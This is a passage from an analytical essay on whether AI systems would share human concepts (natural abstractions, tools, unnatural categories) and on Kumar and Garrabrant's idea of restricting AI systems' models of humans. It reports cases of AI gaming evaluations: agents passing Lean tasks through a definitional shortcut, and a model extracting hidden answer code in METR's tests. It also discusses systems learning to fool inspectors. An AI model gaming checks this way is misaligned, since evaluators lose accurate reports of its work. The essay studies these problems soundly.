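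If Alice's latent is natural, then by the theorem it is a function of whatever latent Bob uses. Bob may think in quite different terms, but he has all the information he needs to work out Alice's latent. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents have this guarantee.

The guarantee requires Alice and Bob to assign the same probabilities to the observations and to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂ in the same way. Bob's latent must also satisfy mediation, meaning it fully explains the connection between the two observations. Alice and Bob may disagree about anything else.

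### An example with two wells

Suppose two wells reach the same groundwater, which is 18 metres below ground in the wet months and 24 metres below in the dry ones. A gauge in each well measures the depth to a tenth of a metre. Ripples make the last digit 1 or 2 at random, independently in each well, so every reading is 18.1, 18.2, 24.1 or 24.2.

Let Alice's latent be the depth in whole metres. She can get it from either reading by dropping the last digit, so it is redundant. In the wet months, each of the four possible pairs of readings has probability 1/4, which is 1/2 × 1/2, so the depth also satisfies mediation.

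Bob might think in terms of seasons instead. He can still work out Alice's depth, because "wet" means 18 and "dry" means 24. A latent that lumped the two depths together would not explain the connection between the wells, because Bob could still infer from a reading of 18.1 in the first well that the second stood at about 18.

Alice may find the last digit of the first reading interesting, but the second well gives no information about it, and Bob can't recover it from the season.

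Real concepts usually meet the conditions only approximately, and the theorem allows for this. Wentworth and Lorell imagine flipping a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and noting which side comes up more often in each. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. After seeing the second batch, an observer still has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, mostly because the coin might be nearly fair. The theorem implies that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result.

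The theorem doesn't guarantee that a given pair of observations has a natural latent, or that real systems will use the natural latents that do exist. Wentworth and Lorell's intuition is that systems often will, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection between the observations, which suits a system with limited capacity. Even if one of a system's internal variables matches the engineer's concept, she still has to find out which one.

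### A screwdriver on the bench and in use

Suppose a system can observe only the shape and material of screwdrivers lying on benches. It can infer the same hardness and stiffness from any piece of a blade, so "hard steel" is a good candidate for a natural latent. The shared design of two screwdrivers of the same model is another. The system can infer the design from either copy, and once it knows the design, the scratches on one copy give it no information about those on the other.

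"India Mark II" could be a natural latent in the same way, across more than five million pumps. This supports Elder's view that copying creates kinds for people to discover, since a system could find the pattern without knowing why people copied the pump. But the same reasoning applies equally to a photocopied doodle, so being a natural latent doesn't make something important.

The shared concept in this case is a design or a material, not "screwdriver" in the everyday sense, which covers flat tips, cross-shaped tips and electric models that look more like pistols. If the system also examined screws, it would notice that they fit the tips. That is a clue to the purpose, but a flat tip also fits under the lid of a paint tin, and the system could not tell from the shape which fit matters.

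Now suppose the system can watch screwdrivers in use. Let X₁ and X₂ be recordings of two jobs, one on a cupboard and one on a bicycle lamp. Either recording alone shows that the tool turns screws, and given that fact, the other details of the two jobs are roughly independent. So the role "turns screws" approximately meets both conditions. A carpenter and a system that made the same predictions about such recordings would share this category.

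The two cases differ in whether the assumption about equal predictions holds. A system that has seen only tools on benches may agree perfectly with the carpenter about how screwdrivers look. If so, the guarantee covers concepts of shape and material, but not concepts of use, because the carpenter can predict what happens after someone picks up the tool and the system can't.

Whether watching people use a tool amounts to modelling them depends on what the recordings contain. The engineer could remove the user's hand from the recordings and keep only the forces and movements, which a robot arm might also have produced. The system would then learn a role in Chandrasekaran and Josephson's sense, an effect the device has in its surroundings, without learning that anybody wants that effect.

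The system would need more than that to predict when somebody will reach for a screwdriver or decide that a screw is tight enough. Those predictions are about human behaviour, so under Kumar and Garrabrant's broad definition, whatever produces them would count as a human model. That model would be very limited and of little help in deceiving an inspector. But if a third of the recordings showed people opening paint tins with screwdrivers, the system would need to know the designer's use plan, or something like it, to tell that the tool was for screws and that opening tins was an improvisation.

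### Tools as solutions to gaps in plans

Wentworth's *What is a Tool?* (2024) tries to explain what the carpenter knows. It starts from the observation that people often make partial plans, leaving gaps they expect to be able to fill later. Someone planning to drive from San Francisco to Las Vegas may choose the main roads but not where to stop for petrol or which exits to take in Bakersfield.

Many plans have similar gaps. Plans to repair a lamp, move a shelf or open a radio all require taking out a screw, and people rarely think about how they will do it. Such gaps form a cluster, and for Wentworth, an object that makes them all easy to fill is a tool for that cluster. He intends the account to cover physical objects, proof techniques in mathematics and even markets.

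Wentworth then asks why different people see the same things as tools. Most of us have come across an object and not known what it was for until we saw somebody use it. He concludes that any agreement about tools rests at least partly on patterns of usage, and not only on the tools' properties. A system that has never seen anyone use anything would therefore lack part of the basis for that agreement.

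Wentworth also notes that seeing a tool used once or a few times is usually enough to tell what it is for. Suppose, with invented figures, that an unfamiliar object is equally likely to be a screwdriver or a chisel, and that people turn screws in 95 per cent of screwdriver uses and 5 per cent of chisel uses. If you see somebody turn a screw with the object, the probability that it is a screwdriver rises to 95 per cent, and a second sighting raises it to about 99.7. This works only because you already had a short list of jobs the object might do. Wentworth thinks people get such a list from the clusters of gaps in their own plans, so they have done most of the learning before they see the tool in use.

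The argument therefore works only if different minds have similar gaps and cluster them similarly. Wentworth says he has part of an argument about the clusters, but he calls the convergence of gaps "a wide-open problem". Nobody has proved that a machine's plans would leave the same problems for later as a carpenter's do.

His account does have implications we can check. People can fill gaps one at a time only if the gaps are mostly independent, so a tool must solve its own problem without creating others. A screwdriver has to work on many different objects, and one that shot flames out of its handle would be no use for building a wooden house. A system could therefore partly test whether something is a tool by checking its side effects on other plans, though it would still need to know what those plans are.

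Tools also change the plans people make. Someone who owns a screwdriver makes more plans that involve screws, and a new tool can create a new cluster. Wentworth suggests that this is why people sometimes need tens of examples to understand a new tool. They learn what it does, start making different plans and then have to revise their idea of what it is for.

One reader of the post doubted that gaps explain anything, arguing that someone who had never heard of screwdrivers would hardly leave "remove this tightly fastened piece of metal" for later, because they wouldn't expect to be able to do it. Wentworth's point about tools changing plans partly addresses this, since the gap and the tool can develop together. But if they do, convergence is less likely, because a system's gaps would depend on which tools its world already contained.

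### Which gaps a machine would share

Some gaps probably don't depend on having human wants. Agents with very different final goals often need the same intermediate ones, which AI researchers call *instrumental convergence*. An agent that doesn't yet know what it will have to do also has a reason to collect resources and make general-purpose tools. Storing energy, lifting and cutting are useful in so many projects that almost any planner in a world like ours would have to deal with them.

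The table is an attempt to sort some gaps by what creates them.

| Gap | What creates it | What a planner without a human model would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting a load | gravity | how much people need to lift |
| Cutting | materials that come in the wrong size | what sort of handle fits a palm |
| Storing energy | supply and demand at different times | when people want light |
| Turning a screw | screws, which somebody had to invent | when a user thinks it is tight enough |
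| Sitting down | a body with hips and knees that gets tired | why anyone would want to |
| Curing an illness | an organism, and somebody who prefers it in one state | which state counts as cured |

The chair is the clearest example of a category that depends on the human body. A system that scanned a million chairs would find a common design, with a flat surface about 45 centimetres from the floor, and could predict the shape of the next chair very well. But its own plans would never require somewhere to sit, so it would have no reason to group chairs with beanbags. Medicine depends on what people want as well as on their bodies, because biology doesn't determine which changes to the body are improvements.

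A pump is closer to the top of the table. The villagers' plans for cooking, washing and watering beans all require getting water out of the ground. A planner whose only goal was to mix concrete or cool an engine would need the same step, so "raise liquid" is a reasonable candidate for a shared concept.

Even so, two planners may disagree about which gaps are similar. A machine that never gets thirsty might treat a pump that delivers 0.5 litres a second for 83 minutes as equivalent to one that delivers 0.03 litres a second for 24 hours, since both supply about 2,500 litres. The difference would matter to someone waiting with a 20-litre bucket, because the slower pump takes more than eleven minutes to fill it.

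### Whether natural abstractions depend on the observer

Wentworth often uses a gas as an example, and critics have questioned whether even its pressure is a natural abstraction for every agent. Suppose an agent cares only about the position of one molecule. It could learn almost nothing about that position from the pressure, so it seems to have no use for the concept of pressure. Pressure would then be natural only for agents that care about large-scale things, as people do.

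Wentworth answers that agents can't freely choose what to track. Molecules in a gas collide so often that tiny measurement errors grow very quickly. After a short time, an agent with ordinary instruments can't predict a molecule's position any better than it could from the gas's pressure, volume and temperature. An agent can ignore some of what it observes, but it can't use distinctions its instruments don't detect.

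Under this reply, abstractions depend on an agent's senses instead of its goals, and Wentworth accepts that. An observer with different senses might summarise the same gas differently. He expects the difference to shrink as agents become more capable, because a capable agent can learn new concepts when it needs them and build instruments for what it can't sense directly, as people built thermal cameras. How much the difference would shrink is an empirical question, and both Wentworth's critics and his defenders want to measure it.

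This reply faces a problem with a restricted system that it doesn't face with AI in general, because the builders deliberately limit what the system can observe so that it won't learn about people. If the system is too limited to get around those restrictions, the argument for convergence is much weaker. If it is capable enough to work out our concepts anyway, it may well work out the people too. Wentworth himself expects a highly capable system to learn the general properties of human beings, because they are relevant to so much of what happens around it. The builders would need a system that could generalise about physical things but had too little evidence to generalise about people, and a specification that includes a lever at waist height already gives it some evidence about people.

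Physics offers another reason for doubt, because there may not be a single best set of concepts for every scale. To calculate the entropy of a gas, physicists usually divide its possible states into cells, and different divisions give different entropies. Temperature corresponds to the motion of molecules in an ordinary gas, but a gas of light has a temperature without having molecules. Different branches of physics describe the world in different terms, and the mathematical limits that connect them are often far from smooth.

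This seems to count more against a unique set of concepts for the whole universe than against the concepts needed to specify a pump. Temperature can still meet Wentworth and Lorell's conditions in both kinds of gas, even though different particles produce it. A system that works with water and steel at human scale could share our concept of pressure without sharing all our other concepts.

Goals can matter even when two agents have the same observations. An agent learning a simplified description of its world can choose the description by how well it predicts or by the value of the actions it supports. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) compares these two methods. When descriptions are scored on prediction, one that merges two states can beat the correct one, even if the best action differs between those states. In one version of the problem, the agent can't discover the mistake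 by acting, because it interprets the results through the same faulty description.

Two wells could be such a pair of states if they have the same depth, temperature and flow but only one contains arsenic. A system that had to predict how they respond to pumping would have good reason to treat them as the same kind, but the best action for someone who wants a drink is different at each well.

### How many concepts fit the same examples

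Yudkowsky argued in *Magical Categories* (2008) that examples alone don't determine which concept a machine will learn. With three yes-or-no properties there are eight kinds of object, and 2⁸, or 256, ways of dividing them into members and non-members of a category. If a teacher labels five of the eight kinds, eight of those divisions still fit the labels. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images, and the number of ways to divide them is 2 to the power of that number. Each labelled image halves the number of divisions that still fit, but people could never label enough images to leave only a few, so the concept the machine learns also depends on how it generalises.

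Yudkowsky was criticising Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then to make that happiness their goal. He imagines that the training pictures include smiles, frowns, cats and boats. Years later the system can build things molecule by molecule, and it has to decide whether a microscopic smiley face is a smile. Both answers fit its training. People reject the smiley face immediately, and Yudkowsky says this is because they know what they want the machine to achieve. For a different purpose, such as sorting paintings, someone might count the Mona Lisa's painted smile as a smile.

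He calls "smile", as Hibbard uses it, an *unnatural category*. Its boundary, like those of the value-laden words in the village's request, depends on complicated human values.

The natural abstraction hypothesis partly answers the argument about numbers. If the environment makes a few concepts far more useful than the rest, a learner doesn't have to search all the possible divisions. A system that already uses the concept of rigidity to predict how things move should need only a few labelled examples to learn that "rigid" refers to it. The hypothesis doesn't help with unnatural categories, where Yudkowsky's argument remains strong. For example, a teacher could label a thousand wells as damaged or undamaged without including one that somebody had cleared of silt.

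### What trained models have learned about objects

The hypothesis would be easier to assess if we could examine the concepts of existing AI systems. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) says it is unclear how far models converge, though most results suggest that models trained for similar tasks sometimes do. It lists possible reasons, including that training tends to find simple solutions and that fewer solutions work for many tasks at once than for one.

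Many comparisons with people use an odd-one-out task. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) describes how online workers looked at photographs of three objects and picked the one least like the other two. Whether two objects are grouped together depends heavily on the third. A tomato and milk go together as food if the third object is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine, because wine and milk are both drinks. The full collection has 4.7 million judgements of 1,854 objects from 12,340 people, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025).

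A vision model represents each picture as a list of numbers. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025) explains how researchers use these lists to pick the odd one out of three pictures. For each pair, they multiply the matching numbers and add up the results. They treat the pair with the highest total as the most similar and the remaining picture as the odd one out. The model's accuracy is the share of cases in which this choice matches the human one, and guessing would give about a third.

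An invented example shows how a model can go wrong when picking the odd one out of three tools. Suppose it gives each object one number for "tall with a narrow waist" and another for "tells the time". An hourglass gets (3, 2), a pepper mill (3, 0) and a digital watch (0, 2). If the model measures the similarity of two objects by the dot product of their numbers, the hourglass and the mill score 9, the hourglass and the watch score 4, and the mill and the watch score 0. The model therefore picks the watch, while someone who thinks about use would pick the mill. Doubling the second number for every object would raise the score for the hourglass and the watch to 16, and the model would then pick the mill.

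Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, found a difference of this kind. They compared the 4.7 million human judgements with 20 million choices derived from VGG-16, an older network that learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The network's choices were based on 24,102 photographs of the same 1,854 objects. They looked for a small set of properties to explain each set of choices, and found 68 for people and 70 for the network. Most of the human properties concerned meaning, such as being food or a piece of technology. The network relied much more on visual properties, such as being round, green or stringy, and four other networks had a similar bias.

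*When AI "thinks" like us*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, reports that vision models have difficulty with objects that are related in meaning but look unlike each other. This matters for functional kinds, whose members often look different. Researchers from the institute and elsewhere, working with Google DeepMind, reduced the difficulty by building human semantic structure into the models. This is sensible for most purposes, but a system that isn't told about people couldn't use it, because that structure came from people.

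Models that learn from language do better. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from language models and from models that also accept images. They found that 66 properties could describe how the models represented the 1,854 objects. People could interpret these properties, and the objects formed groups similar, though not identical, to human ones. Xinhua (2025) reports that the models with image input were more consistent with human choices. These results pool tools with animals, food and other objects, so a model could match people well on average and still sort tools by shape.

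Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, provide more specific evidence about what is missing. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini to rate about 4,442 words on the same scales people had used. Some scales measured emotion or how easy a thing is to imagine, and others measured how much people experience it through a sense such as smell, or through actions with a part of the body.

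Xu and colleagues then checked, for each model and scale, whether the model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other. They found no evidence of a shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons on scales that didn't involve the senses or the body, 4 of 24 on scales for the senses, and 2 of 20 on scales for bodily action. Models also trained on images did better on the scales related to vision.

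Bodily action is especially relevant to tools, since understanding a hammer includes knowing how to swing one. The study suggests that even a vast amount of human writing doesn't fully convey this knowledge. Developers have since replaced all four models, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current systems. A restricted system would start with much less human information than any of those four had.

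People's judgements also depend somewhat on whether a thing is shown or described to them. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025) found that similarity judgements based on pictures and on language largely agreed. But a model that combined vision with language matched the picture judgements better than one that used language alone, probably because captions leave out visual detail.

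### Why these models cannot settle the question, and what could

All these models learned from human records. In the training text, people explained what objects were for, and photographers chose what to photograph and which side to show. Even VGG-16, which was trained only on images, learned from photographs labeled with categories that people had chosen. When such a model groups tools as people do, the cause might be the structure of the world, the human choices in the data, or both. The results therefore show that a machine can learn our categories from human data, but not that it would have arrived at them without it.

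Disagreement with human categories is equally hard to interpret. A network may group an hourglass with a pepper mill because "clock" is not a natural abstraction, or because it was trained only on still photographs and never on a task that requires measuring time. Training a larger model on more of the internet would not show which explanation is correct.

A better experiment would train systems in a simulated world that contained no people, human writing or human labels. The systems would have to move liquids, join materials and store energy to meet randomly generated goals, and they could build objects to help. The researchers would then introduce simulated versions of human tools and compare three conditions. One group of systems would see only the tools' shapes and materials. A second group would also see the tools in action, with forces and movements but no users. A third would see simulated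 people using them.

The researchers could then measure how many labelled examples each system needed before it could sort new objects as people do. They would have to limit how much the labelling step could learn, or it might create the human category instead of finding one the system already had. If Wentworth is right, the second group should learn "pump" and "knife" from a few examples, and the third group should do much better than the others on "chair". If the second group needed hundreds of examples for "pump", there would be little reason to hope for a shared vocabulary for tools. The researchers should also test whether the systems in the second group could predict the height, strength or wishes of the absent users, because a system that could would have learned a model of people from the tools alone.

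The designers of the simulation would still have to choose its materials, bodies and goals, and they could easily build human distinctions into it by accident. They could check for this by repeating the experiment in worlds with weak gravity or no screws, and with agents that have no hands. If a concept still appeared after all these changes, its word would be much safer to leave untranslated in a task than the word for a concept that appeared only when the simulated world resembled a workshop.

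## Choosing tasks that can be stated in physical or formal terms, and judging the results

Until somebody runs such an experiment, engineers won't know which tool words they can safely leave untranslated, but they can choose tasks that need few of those words. The table ranks six real tasks by how much purpose vocabulary remains after a careful translation, from least to most. The order is a matter of judgement, and a particular chip or program could easily belong a row higher or lower.

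| Task | What the system receives | What people decided beforehand | What people must judge afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a stated theorem | a formal statement and the rules of logic | that the statement matches what mathematicians mean | whether the proof teaches them anything |
| Predicting a protein's structure | the sequence of its building blocks | how close a prediction has to be | whether this is the shape that matters in the body |
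| Finding a material with a given band gap | a target energy and a way to calculate it | the target, from an intended use | whether the material is safe, durable and cheap |
| Laying out a chip | components, connections and a cost formula | the weights in the formula | whether the finished chip is fast and cool enough |
| Writing a working program | existing code, a request and perhaps some tests | which behaviour the tests check | whether the program does what its users wanted |
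| Designing a city's transit system | a map, travel figures and a budget | whose journeys count, and how much | nearly everything, including fairness |

### Theorems

Mathematicians can state a theorem without referring to any purpose, and a computer can check the proof. Many now write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which each step of an argument is a piece of code. A small program called the kernel checks every step against the rules of logic.

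On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with help from Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function closely linked to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines long. Alpöge says that is far too long for any human to check, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

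People did have to check the formal statement of the hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the version already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described the work on it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year earlier, so probably no one adjusted the statement to suit the proof. The remaining checks required no opinion about what the hypothesis ought to mean. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly Mathlib's statement, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof.

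Claude learned from human writing, so it is not a restricted system. But a persuasive style has no effect on the proof checker's kernel. The checker therefore provides the independence from the system's output that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted in an audit. This makes a restricted system less necessary for proving theorems than for most other tasks.

The main risk with a formal task is that it is stated wrongly. A Sidon set is a set of whole numbers in which no difference occurs twice. It is "perfect" for a number v if its differences give every nonzero remainder exactly once on division by v. For example, {1, 2, 4} is perfect for 7, because its differences give each remainder from 1 to 6 exactly once. The mathematician Paul Erdős asked whether every finite Sidon set can be extended to a perfect one. *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof* (2025)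 reports that a public collection of formal conjectures had stated this problem wrongly by accidentally allowing v to be 0. In that case differences are compared as ordinary integers instead of remainders, which changes the question. The mathematicians let ChatGPT write their whole Lean proof, but they checked the statement themselves.

A system that searches for any acceptable proof can exploit such gaps. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that got 34 of 71 Lean tasks accepted through a shortcut in a definition, without really proving anything. A statement can also be vague before anyone formalises it. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) records that when an AI system called Aristotle solved another of Erdős's problems in January 2026, the version on the website was unclear about what Erdős had intended.

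A checked proof of a correct statement may still not provide what a reader wants. In September 2026 OpenAI published a paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, together with a Lean proof that a smooth flow can break down. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports that the paper and the Lean proof don't match. In one place, the paper claims to control the first m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5.

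They also show how a mismatch can hide a mistake. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a false proof of this, which factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, but the polynomial is 1. When they asked the chatbot to write the argument in Lean, it produced a correct proof with the correct factors. The Lean check was sound, but it provided no evidence for the original argument.

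Bastounis and his co-authors do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong, and Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true can therefore rely on the code, but reusing a step from the paper requires checking that step separately.

### Proteins, materials and chips

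People choose how to score a predicted protein structure, even though the structure itself is a physical fact. One common score averages the shares of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. (An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre.) Suppose a protein has 100 amino acids and the shares are 60, 80, 95 and 100 per cent, which gives a score of about 84. A drug designer cares mostly about the pocket where a drug would bind. The score would be the same whether or not the dozen amino acids around that pocket were among the 20 that are more than 2 ångströms out. Boltz-2, a program released in 2025 by researchers at MIT and the drug company Recursion, also predicts how tightly a molecule binds, which is closer to what the designer wants to know.

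A material's band gap is the smallest energy that frees one of its electrons to carry current. For a simple solar cell, the theoretical best value is about 1.34 electronvolts, and a designer can specify that value without mentioning sunlight. The compound methylammonium lead iodide comes fairly close, at about 1.6, and makes efficient cells. But it breaks down in damp air and contains lead that can dissolve in water, so a specification that gave only the band gap would leave out much of what people want from a roof panel.

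The system may also be optimizing a calculated value that differs from the measured one. The usual quick calculation puts silicon's band gap at about 0.6 electronvolts, though laboratories measure 1.1. A search that relied on this calculation could choose materials that meet the target in the calculation but not in the laboratory. Microsoft's MatterGen, a program that proposes crystals with requested properties, had a milder version of this problem in 2025. Its developers asked for a stiffness of 200 gigapascals, and a laboratory made the crystal and measured 169.

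A system lays out a chip by arranging components to minimise a weighted sum of wire length, crowding and density. The sum contains no purpose words, but it is a substitute for speed and power consumption, which engineers can calculate properly only later. In 2023 researchers at the University of California San Diego tested Google's layout method and found that a lower sum did not reliably predict a better finished layout. Google's researchers disputed how the San Diego team had run the comparison.

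### Evolved circuits

Two older experiments used real electronics to score designs, which removed the mistakes of a simulation but introduced others. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) wanted a circuit that could distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone. He used 100 cells of a reconfigurable chip, with 1,800 bits specifying their configuration. A computer loaded 50 random configurations onto the chip in turn, scored each one, then combined and altered the best to make the next 50. The score was the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. Thompson had to adjust the formula so that a circuit that merely connected its input to its output would score zero.

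After about 4,100 generations, the circuit switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts. It had no clock, although each cell reacted about 100,000 times faster than the tones the circuit had to time. Some of the cells it needed had no connection by which they could affect its output. Thompson suspected that they acted through the power supply or electromagnetic effects.

The circuit worked over the range of about 10 degrees in which it had evolved, but the output flickered when Thompson warmed the chip to 43 degrees or cooled it to 23.5. When he moved the design to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. Any engineer asking for a tone detector would assume it should work on every chip of that type, but the score did not require this. Thompson proposed testing each design on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages.

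Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio*, describe a worse failure. Layzell wanted ten transistors to oscillate at 25 kilohertz. Oscillation is very unlikely to arise by chance, so he also rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise. Ten of the twenty runs produced real oscillators. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily, because they had become radios. They used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers, which stayed steady enough during the two milliseconds in which Layzell measured them. Several successful oscillators also depended on their surroundings, and stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

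The score described the signal Layzell wanted but didn't require the circuit to generate it. No part of his equipment modelled people or tried to please them, so a restricted system could make the same kind of mistake. Leaving out human models reduces the danger that a system will learn what its inspectors like, but it doesn't help with requirements the inspectors forgot to write down.

### Programs and hidden tests

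Software companies score AI systems in a similar way, with tests instead of voltages. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real software projects. An AI system receives the code and a description of a fault, and has to change the code to pass tests that the system can't see. The benchmark's designers took these tests from the project programmers' own fix for the fault.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4 per cent). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct program didn't need. In 26 more, the tests checked for functions that weren't in the problem description.

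In one case, a user wanted a diagram tool to show the types of variables. The tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the request, so any solution that used a different name failed, even if it showed the types correctly.

A model could still pass such tests if it had seen the project during training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model recalled the software's release notes, which mention a setting that the tests required but the task description left out. A restricted system would have failed that problem even if its programming was perfect.

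OpenAI advised people to use SWE-bench Pro instead, and later withdrew that advice as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review flagged 200 tasks, and human engineers flagged 249. The engineers found some tests that were too strict and others that checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass. The best models had passed 80.3 per cent of the tasks. If only 70 per cent are sound, at least a tenth of the set must be broken tasks that those models passed.

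A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimates that 15 to 24 per cent of tasks are unsolvable. It says some tests measure whether a model can guess the maintainers' intentions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models passed by copying answers from the projects' histories.

Whether copying counts as success depends on what the examiners wanted. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, meaning how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

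METR's estimate is 11.3 hours if it counts cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counts cheating as success. If it leaves out attempts that involved cheating, the estimate is 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust. All three calculations use the same records of what the model did. The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest because the calculations treat cheating differently, and what counts as cheating depends on the purpose of the task.

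### A city's transit system

Programs at least have tests, however bad. Kumar and Garrabrant's example task, having an AI system design a new city's mass transit, is much harder to specify. It is easier than specifying human values in general, but reliability and travel time each leave a lot out as measures of a transit system. One reader of their proposal thought transit was an unusually easy case because these measures are short and don't mention people's values.

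Suppose a new plan saves 4 minutes a day for each of 9,000 people near the centre and adds an hour for each of 500 people at the edge. It saves 36,000 minutes in total and adds 30,000, so the average journey gets shorter. Whether the plan is better depends on how much people in the city mind making the outskirts harder to reach. Measuring reliability raises similar problems. Germany's national railway leaves cancelled trains out of its punctuality figures, so cancelling a very late train improves them.

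The planners could give the system more measures and a weight for each. They often count a minute of waiting as about two minutes of riding, because passengers dislike waiting more. The system would also need a prediction of human behaviour, namely how many people would give up their cars if a train ran every five minutes. A restricted system could still handle parts of the job, such as finding the cheapest tunnel between two fixed stations.

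This is a problem for Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal, because transit is also where an independent audit would help most. No kernel can check a transit plan, so the city has to rely on people's judgement, which a system with a good model of humans can learn to satisfy. The proposal seems most useful for tasks in the middle of the table, such as materials and chips, which people can state in physical terms but whose results they cannot fully check.

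### What a specification reveals about people

Critics object that even a purely physical specification contains information about people. A furniture maker who asks for a seat 45 centimetres high reveals roughly how long a human lower leg is. If every whole number of centimetres from 35 to 66 was equally likely beforehand, the figure provides 5 bits of information, since it picks one of 32 possibilities. A capable system could combine many such clues. Software reveals more, because it contains names and comments that programmers wrote for each other.

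Some critics think builders would also miss clues about humans. People easily mistake features of their own thinking for features of the world, so builders who believe they have removed every trace of humans are probably wrong. Reducing the total amount of human modelling might even make what remains harder to find. A system that has to satisfy people who inspect its reasoning is also likely to learn about them.

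Given these objections, no one can guarantee that a system has no information about people. But a leg measurement, like the list of vases and floors, would be little help in fooling an inspector. One commenter on Kumar and Garrabrant's post imagines a police analyst who trains a simple statistical model to predict which crimes detectives will solve. That model contains information about human behaviour, yet nobody would expect it to plan the perfect crime. The amount and kind of information matter, and so does what the system can do with it. Builders should test what a system can predict about its users instead of assuming that a specification that leaves out human purposes has also kept out information about people.

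### How much information the task needs

Another objection is that useful work requires too much information about what people want. Each bit of information halves the number of behaviours a system might choose. If one in a million of the pumps it could design would suit the village, selecting those pumps takes about 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. The critic who made this argument accepts that an impact measure supplies a few bits, but thinks the most useful systems will be those that learn the most about human wants. If so, there is a limit to how useful a system can be without that knowledge.

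However, the bits don't all have to come from a human model. People can supply some in the specification and others by choosing among finished designs. Picking the best of eight pumps adds 3 bits. Many of the bits in a design aren't about people. Thompson specified two tones and a way of scoring, and the search found the 1,800 settings by testing them on the chip. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines, given the definitions in Mathlib, and the other 17 million lines contain no further instructions about what mathematicians want.

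So the objection is weak for theorems but strong for transit, where every neighbourhood adds its own wishes. The critic also argues that developers who leave out human models give up performance, which they can do only if they have a long lead or their rivals agree to do the same. That seems right for general-purpose AI, but a company that wants better valves has less to lose, because its system has to be good only at valves.

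In a later discussion, Garrabrant argued that manipulation and poor oversight are separate risks, and that avoiding human models deserves some effort because few people work on it. One commenter illustrated the value of a second approach by calculating that if three independent safety measures each have a 60 per cent chance of preventing a disaster, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 per cent. If all three fail in the same circumstances, the chance remains 60 per cent. Methods that don't depend on human models may well fail in different circumstances from those that do, but nobody has measured how independent they are.

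### Putting a solved task to use

Kumar and Garrabrant themselves ask what people would do with a system that had solved theorem proving or atomic-scale manufacturing. Giving everyone access to it wouldn't obviously lead to a future people want. Most paid work is also quite unlike the tasks at the top of the table. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that most jobs involve dealing with other people and have measures of success that no algorithm can score.

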